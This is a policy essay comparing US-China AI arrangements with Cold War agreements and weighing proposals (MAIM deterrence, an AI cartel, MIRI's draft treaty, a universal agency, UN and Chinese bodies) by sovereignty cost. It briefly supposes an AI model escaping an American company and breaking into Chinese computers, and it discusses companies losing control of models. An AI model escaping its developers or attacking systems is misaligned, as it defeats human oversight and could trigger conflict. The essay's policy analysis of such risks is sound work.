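American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range in the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before the first missile agreements. The agreement barred commanders from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and required them to use agreed signals. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or their weapons.

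In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents had become much less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations may explain part of the decline, but the decline lasted into the tense early 1980s, which suggests that the rules and meetings helped. They did not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

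Both Cold War measures were signed agreements with specific duties, so calling them "voluntary" understates what the governments had accepted. The AI channel has been much vaguer so far.

#### Would an AI incident channel work?

A September 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union may be a better model for the channel. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Officials could argue about individual cases, but they knew what kind of event to report.

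An AI warning could be just as useful. If a model escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, Chinese officials might think the American government was attacking them, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. But they would have to decide whether to believe it, since a government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident. In 1967 Soviet forces could watch where Johnson's aircraft went, but outsiders would find it much harder to establish who gave an AI system its instructions.

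Washington might also hesitate to send the warning, because doing so would tell a rival that an American company had lost control of a model and perhaps reveal what the model could do. The government might not know in time, because the company would probably notice first. Both countries would therefore need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents quickly.

A channel is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. According to CBS News, analysts thought the working groups from the September summit could help prevent disputes from escalating. That is plausible if both governments keep the groups going when relations are bad.

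### What the two governments did not sign

The United States and China have both stayed out of broader declarations. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a non-binding declaration with 20 principles, but the United States and China did not. The signatories affirmed that humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI, and they supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing.

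Nine months later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions, so human responsibility was probably not the main obstacle in A Coruña. The declaration also encouraged governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, and it came from a process that neither power controlled. Kratsios's remarks about global governance suggest that Washington objects to the process. China's reasons are less clear. It endorsed a call for responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023 but not the Seoul document in 2024.

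The United States and China also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada and the large American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The promise to share alerts resembles the one that Washington and Beijing made to each other in September.

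UN talks on autonomous weapons could eventually go further. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so either the United States or China could have blocked the decision and could still block the final text.

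### From declaration to treaty

The table places these steps on the range of arrangements that runs from unspoken restraint to a global authority.

| Step | Form | Means of checking | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Leaders' agreement, in a meeting readout | None | Parallel declaration |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Matching texts from the two governments | Each side knows whether the talks happen | Parallel declaration, with no limit on AI |
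| Incident channel, September 2026 | Matching texts; details still missing | None for incidents that a government conceals | Parallel declaration, with no limit on AI |
| Humans in major military actions, November 2026 | Bessent's account and a more general remark by Xi | None | Short of a parallel declaration |
| A Coruña declaration and Paris Call, 2026 | Non-binding texts | No inspections | Joint declarations, without the United States or China |
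| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Decision to draft a text | Undecided | Possibly a treaty |

Everything Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI is at or below what Dean Rusk called the bottom of the ladder of obligations. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a single text for the 1963 resolution on weapons in orbit, but the Shenzhen promise has no text that both governments have accepted. Washington and Beijing could produce one without inspectors or a treaty by publishing the same sentence and explaining which military actions it covers.

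Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreement among all the members is unlikely because, according to Stan, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two leaders could still settle the wording between themselves, but Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, identified only tariffs as unfinished business for their meeting.

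## What AI agreements have been proposed, and how much sovereignty would each cost?

The United States and China have given up very little sovereignty through the promises they have exchanged on AI so far. Proposals for further agreements range from inviting more countries to join one of those promises to moving every sizeable cluster of AI chips into buildings that foreign inspectors can enter. The more ambitious proposals also need a way to handle countries that never agreed to them.

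### Narrow promises about military AI

Countries would give up the least sovereignty under proposals that limit particular uses of AI but not its development. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026 by Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on the subject since October 2019, according to Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*. Participants in such talks can try out ideas without either government having to defend them.

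Stokes (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, suggested that Trump and Xi invite other nuclear powers to join the 2024 US-Chinese promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. France and Britain have already made similar statements, so Russia is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has not. Russia does not appear to have joined at the Shenzhen summit between Trump, Putin and Xi.

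A government that promises not to let a machine start a nuclear war gives up a little freedom of action. Nobody inspects it, it can change its mind without notice, and a rival that suspects a breach can only complain or drop its own promise. Even if no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, each may fear that the other is automating its command system to gain speed, and a shared text gives it grounds to ask about this.

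Stokes also wants the governments to work out how to verify the promise. Verification would require them to give up much more sovereignty, because each would have to open its nuclear command systems to a rival.

### Deterrence instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals could also restrain each other without signing anything. According to the paper, a state close to building superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly everything, would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished. If every government expected this, none would openly bid for dominance.

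They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes the situation between AI superpowers. A rival could climb a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. spying on developers' messages, phones and buildings;
2. secretly degrading a training run or making chips fail more often;
3. openly hacking data centres or the power stations that supply them;
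4. attacking those sites physically;
5. widening the conflict, for example by threatening targets unrelated to AI.

The target would find it hard to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. Without verification and a threat of force, they say, each side would continue in secret. They also oppose an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, because satellites would easily find it and China would respond before it succeeded.

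They still favour some agreements. Governments could explain the steps of their escalation ladders to each other and build data centres far from cities. They could also agree not to fortify those data centres, much as the 1972 ABM Treaty kept both superpowers open to attack. Each side could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help it avoid attacking ordinary commercial data centres.

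Deterrence would reduce a state's sovereignty, even though it involves no treaty and the state formally accepts no limits. The state could no longer safely build the most powerful AI, and its rival would decide when a project had gone too far. The state would also lose any secrets the rival's spies could reach.

The plan depends on each side knowing what the other will do, but its least provocative attacks rely on secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which makes an attack harder to recognize. A developer that mistakes an attack for a software fault will fix it and continue training. They propose that governments make their readiness to attack common knowledge in advance.

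That might deter a rival, but it could also encourage attacks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues for Perry World House and RAND, includes a chapter by Karl Mueller on preventing such attacks. He points out that threats of retaliation do little to deter sabotage that nobody can trace. He also warns that a government might attack because it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, even if that weapon is impossible. James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AI will ever make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, nuclear-armed states have less reason to sabotage each other's AI than MAIM assumes.

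The American anti-satellite missile of the 1960s posed a similar threat to Soviet bombs in orbit, but its crews would have had a satellite to track. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about thousands of copies of an AI system that does research designing their own successors. The data centre running them would look like any other busy data centre from outside, so a rival would depend on spies to know when to act.

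### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control for AI to fail because military and civilian systems look alike. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, they propose making them distinguishable. Leading states and companies would form a cartel to set common standards for military AI, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Outsiders could then tell a military system from a civilian one without examining its code.

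Members of the cartel would give up some freedom to use the same AI systems for war and business, and some secrecy about which systems their armed forces use. The cartel would not limit how powerful AI could become. Companies would have commercial reasons to comply, because governments might pay more for approved products and help with the cost, and a company that refused could lose access to valuable markets. A member could presumably leave at any time if it accepted those losses.

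A government that wanted to cheat could run military software on civilian machines, and the label would then make its rival feel safer than it was. Vaynman and Volpe answer that rivals share an interest in avoiding a world where nobody can verify anything. That interest is real but weakest for a government with something to hide. Armed forces that buy ordinary commercial models would also find it expensive to separate military systems from civilian ones.

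Even a cartel that worked perfectly would do nothing about a civilian model that escaped its developer's control. The cartel would suit governments that mainly fear each other's armies.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop all AI progress until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft with fifteen articles. People could keep using existing models.

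| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it at the site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |
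| Research that would advance frontier AI or make monitoring harder | Restricted |

The limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, helps enforce the limits on training. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster is too slow to break it. But the same cluster could pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so that threshold depends on developers reporting their own work.

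Without the restrictions on research, the computation needed to give an AI system a particular ability would keep falling by about two-thirds a year, until ordinary computers could produce dangerous AI. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors would work inside organisations that seemed likely to break the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

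The same trend is already weakening the draft's main threshold. At that rate, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 could do about as much as one with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

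#### Who decides

The United States and China would be the first two members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could therefore block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, or a ruling that it had broken the agreement. Gromyko demanded a similar veto over punishment in 1946.

Both countries would still give up a great deal of sovereignty. A Chinese inspector could stop an American company from starting any training run above 10²² FLOP, and an American inspector could do the same in China.

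The veto would not protect either country from attack. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. It could do so only as a last resort, and the council would review its actions. Enforcement between Washington and Beijing would thus depend on the same threat of sabotage as in Hendrycks and colleagues' plan. The main difference is that each would have promised not to retaliate against a measured attack.

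A country could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a condition also found in the 1963 test ban. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or hand them over. As under the Baruch Plan, it would leave without the technology that made leaving worthwhile. It could still face attack after leaving if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties.

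#### Would either government sign?

Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement and that neither government was worried enough to accept it in 2025. They argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, because nobody tolerates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from other technologies. They also suggest starting with confidence-building measures and adding limits later. Nuclear arms control did develop in steps, but a government can stop after the easy ones.

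Another objection is that governments could use the systems that monitor chips and researchers to repress their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is more dangerous, since it might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That comparison persuades only readers who already expect superintelligence to arrive soon.

### An agency for every country

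*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets nearly the same limits. The main difference is that it gives an International Superintelligence Agency the power to enforce them. This draft is the closest of these designs to an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

| | MIRI's coalition | The universal agency |
|---|---|---|
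| Council | The United States and China, who may admit others | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Every council member must agree | A majority of the council must agree |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors approve it | The agency approves it |
| Information about declared training runs | The United States and China receive all of it | The agency keeps it unless it finds a violation |
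| Amendments | Take effect when the council agrees | Fail if any member state objects |

The universal agency would be a full global authority, because a majority of the council could send inspectors into the United States or China at 24 hours' notice. The inspected government could reject individual inspectors but could not refuse the visit.

Most other countries, however, would give up less sovereignty by joining the universal agency than by joining the coalition. They could vote for council members and block amendments, and they would not have to share their AI companies' training records with two stronger rivals.

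#### The United Nations and China's new organisation

Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has made a less detailed proposal. On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged governments to create within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements.

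He told the Security Council the next day that they also needed common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The proposal does not specify who would inspect, what would happen after a breach or how a state could leave, so states could end up giving up almost no sovereignty or a great deal.

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which provides evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which provides a place to talk. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Neither body has power over any government.

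China has founded a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement to create it (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

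The World AI Cooperation Organization's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* quotes early plans to draft technical and ethical guidelines and admit any willing government. Members would appear to give up little sovereignty by joining, since these aims would not limit what they may build or let inspectors in. The organisation could still give China more influence over technical standards.

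The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. This position may be easy for China to take while the United States refuses such oversight, and China's veto in the Security Council would protect it from punishment there.

### Why Washington objects

The Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI throughout 2026. In February, Michael Kratsios of the White House told a summit in New Delhi that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle AI, which he called "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

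American officials have tried to persuade other governments too, including the rest of the G20. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department offered them "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

The administration opposes central control because it thinks each country should make its own rules, and it opposes new limits because it expects them to slow economic growth. Kratsios made both arguments to the Security Council in September. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that he saw no reason to pause the technology or restrict it through new global structures.

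Only the objection to central control is about sovereignty. It rules out the universal agency, and it is hard to reconcile with MIRI's coalition, in which a Chinese inspector could stop an American training run. But it is compatible with reciprocal limits like those in New START, which no central body enforced. The economic argument applies to any serious limit, even one that Washington and Beijing negotiated alone.

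Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* replies that guarding national sovereignty will not protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad creates with AI. This is a good reason to cooperate with other countries, but it does not show that a central body has to run the cooperation.

### What about everyone else?

Guterres objects to leaving AI to the leading powers for a different reason. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said in Shanghai in July (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He argues that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, because some are much less able than others to deal with the dangers (EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

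Smaller states also want the benefits. At the summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed pools of chips that countries in a region could share. Under MIRI's coalition draft, a Caribbean pool with more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and its users would need American and Chinese permission for larger training runs. Caribbean governments would have a vote on those rules only if the United States and China gave them one.

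The table shows what a state would give up under each design. The coalition appears twice because its founders would keep powers that other members would lose.

| Design | Freedom of action | Secrecy | Right to leave | Final say on breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise on nuclear decisions | Gives up a little | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Loses the most powerful AI in practice | Loses whatever spies can reach | Has no treaty to leave | Rivals judge for themselves |
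| AI cartel | Must separate military from civilian AI | Gives up some | Keeps it, at a commercial cost | Probably shares it with other members |
| MIRI's coalition, for the United States and China | Gives up most new AI development | Gives up much to the other | Must give up its large chip clusters first | Can veto a ruling but not an attack |
| MIRI's coalition, for other members | The same | Gives up much to both powers | The same | Loses it |
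| Universal agency | The same | Gives up much to the agency | The same | Loses it to a majority |

#### Does a coalition that coerces outsiders avoid a global authority?

MIRI's coalition would also act against countries that never joined. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips and might impose sanctions. If a country outside the coalition still tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues justify this by citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article recognises the right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run counts as one.

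By contrast, the 1963 resolution on orbit only called on other states to follow the superpowers' example, and the Outer Space Treaty bound only the states that joined it. When China stayed out, neither superpower responded by attacking its satellites.

The coalition would mostly spare Washington and Beijing from answering to a global authority, because neither could be outvoted. But it could inspect or punish other countries without their consent, so it would be a global authority to them. It makes little difference to those countries that two governments would control it instead of the UN.

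A defender of the coalition could answer that superintelligence built in one country would endanger people in all the others, so no state has a right to build it alone. If strong evidence of this danger emerged, most governments would probably join willingly, but one that refused could still cause a disaster. The case for coercion therefore depends on how certain the danger is, and governments disagree about that.

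Some outsiders would also have enough leverage to bargain. The coalition could not track new chips without help from Taiwan, the main producer. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear material. Countries that hosted tracking stations had similar influence over the Outer Space Treaty.

The United States and China may not need to coerce anyone at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only these two countries stopped, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. During that time, the two powers could limit only themselves and negotiate with the governments whose companies or chips would matter next.
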